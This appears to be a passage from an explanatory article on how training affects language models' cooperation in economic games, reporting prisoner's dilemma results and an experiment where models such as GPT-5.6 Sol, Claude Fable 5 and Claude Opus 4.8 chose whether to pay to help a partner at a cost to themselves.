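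Most of the difference appears to be between the reasoning models and an ordinary one. Against GPT-4o-mini, every reasoning version won all ten prisoner's dilemmas, while the ordinary Qwen 2.5 7B won none. But when the ordinary model played itself, both sides defected in 17 of 20 games, so its failure to win is little evidence of a firm cooperative norm. The two tests also used different prompts and opponents.

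Mathematics is further from bargaining than economics is, and training on it had inconsistent effects among the checkpoints that Liu and colleagues compared. Contributions collapsed in one model family, while average cooperation barely changed in another. A controlled test would start from one model that shares reliably, train some copies on mathematics and others on their own winnings, and then test them all on games that were not used in either kind of training. Another group of copies could train on the same mathematics problems with randomly assigned rewards. If sharing fell just as much in that group, better mathematical reasoning would not be the cause.

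Current commercial models offer rougher evidence, because their developers presumably used a great deal of task-reward training along with preference training. In another of Malenfant's experiments, scripted partners ensured that paying to check for the other agent always led to success, and he varied how much of the team's reward went to the model. If the fee is k and the model's share of the reward is α, checking benefits the model only when

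α > 0.35 + k

The 0.35 is the private reward a model gives up by helping. With a fee of 0.10, for instance, a model that receives 40 per cent of the team's reward loses by helping, although the team gains.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed this boundary almost exactly. It never helped when its share was just too small and always helped when it was just large enough. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9 per cent of the decisions where helping lowered its own payoff, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3 per cent. All three models correctly identified which choice gave them the higher payoff every time Malenfant asked, so miscalculation does not explain why the Claude models helped at a loss. In their written reasons for helping, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritised keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice.

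Task rewards don't have to remove every tendency to help at a cost, at least when developers combine them with other training. But Fable 5 was far less helpful when its partners were other models instead of scripts. With model partners, it checked for its partner in 56 per cent of cases when checking was free and in none when the fee was 0.40, and the team never succeeded at any fee. It may have helped only when it could be sure the help would work. Wanting to prevent an unsafe choice is also a different motive from wanting an equal division, and safety training alone could have strengthened the first.
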